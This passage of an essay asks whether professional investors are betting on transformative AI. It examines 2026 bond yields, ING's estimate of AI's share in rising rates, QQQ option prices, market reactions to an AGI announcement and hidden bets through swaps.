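Money could also matter more once transformative AI arrives. In Maresca's first model, a household's wealth at that point determines its share of the income from automated work, so households compete to save beforehand.

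### Are professionals making these trades?

If professionals were making these trades on a large scale, long-term real interest rates should be much higher. The 10-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). Halperin thinks hyperscalers' spending explains part of the rise since 2021, but that rates are far below the level a singularity would imply (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026).

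The 30-year yield rose from 4.63% on 27 February 2026 to 5.66% on 5 October. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that the rise in 10-year yields since February was mostly in real yields, so higher expected inflation can't explain most of it. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank suggested that investors might expect AI to cause a productivity boom (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*).

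The Dutch bank ING estimated that AI explained about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields, mostly by raising growth expectations, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). A fifth of the 30-year bond's rise is about 0.2 percentage points. In Chow and colleagues' model, even a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add 0.5 percentage points. ING's estimate fits investors expecting slightly faster growth much better than it fits widespread bets on explosive growth.

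Even that small effect is disputed. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, described how yields fell sharply on 15 October during a scare about AI, despite bad news on inflation. This suggests that optimism about AI had been holding yields up, though yields also fall when frightened investors buy government bonds for safety. Three weeks later AI shares fell again and yields barely moved. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, concluded that government deficits were the real cause of high yields.

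Another sign would be unusually high prices for call options with distant strike prices, since heavy buying would push those prices up. In the 2024 prices for QQQ, the call at $720 cost less than a standard pricing formula implied ($8.50 instead of $9.70), while the call at $485 cost more ($77.40 instead of $64.24). Heavy buying for AGI would produce the opposite pattern, but these prices cover only one fund on one day more than two years ago.

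Professionals might also respond when someone announces AGI. Huang said on 6 September that OpenAI's Astra model had achieved it. On the next trading day, CoreWeave's shares rose 15% and SoftBank's rose 2%, while Nvidia's fell 2%. The analyst Gil Luria thought investors were favouring companies tied to OpenAI, which had regained the lead over its rivals. Roytburg reports that Astra had little effect on real interest rates.

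Pension funds and endowments could make the largest change by replacing long bonds with shares, land and materials, and giving AGI as the reason. Their advisers discuss AI at length. Cambridge Associates, one such adviser, wrote in *AI Investing After the First Wave* (2026) that disruption was "no longer a distant possibility". It cited better models, wider use by companies and growing revenue, all of which could justify buying AI shares even for an investor who doesn't expect AGI.

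Some professional bets would be hard to see. A hedge fund can bet on higher interest rates through swaps, which 13F filings leave out, and a manager can take out a large fixed-rate mortgage without telling clients. A few people could make such bets without affecting prices, but yields would rise if many large funds did, even if they kept their reasons secret.
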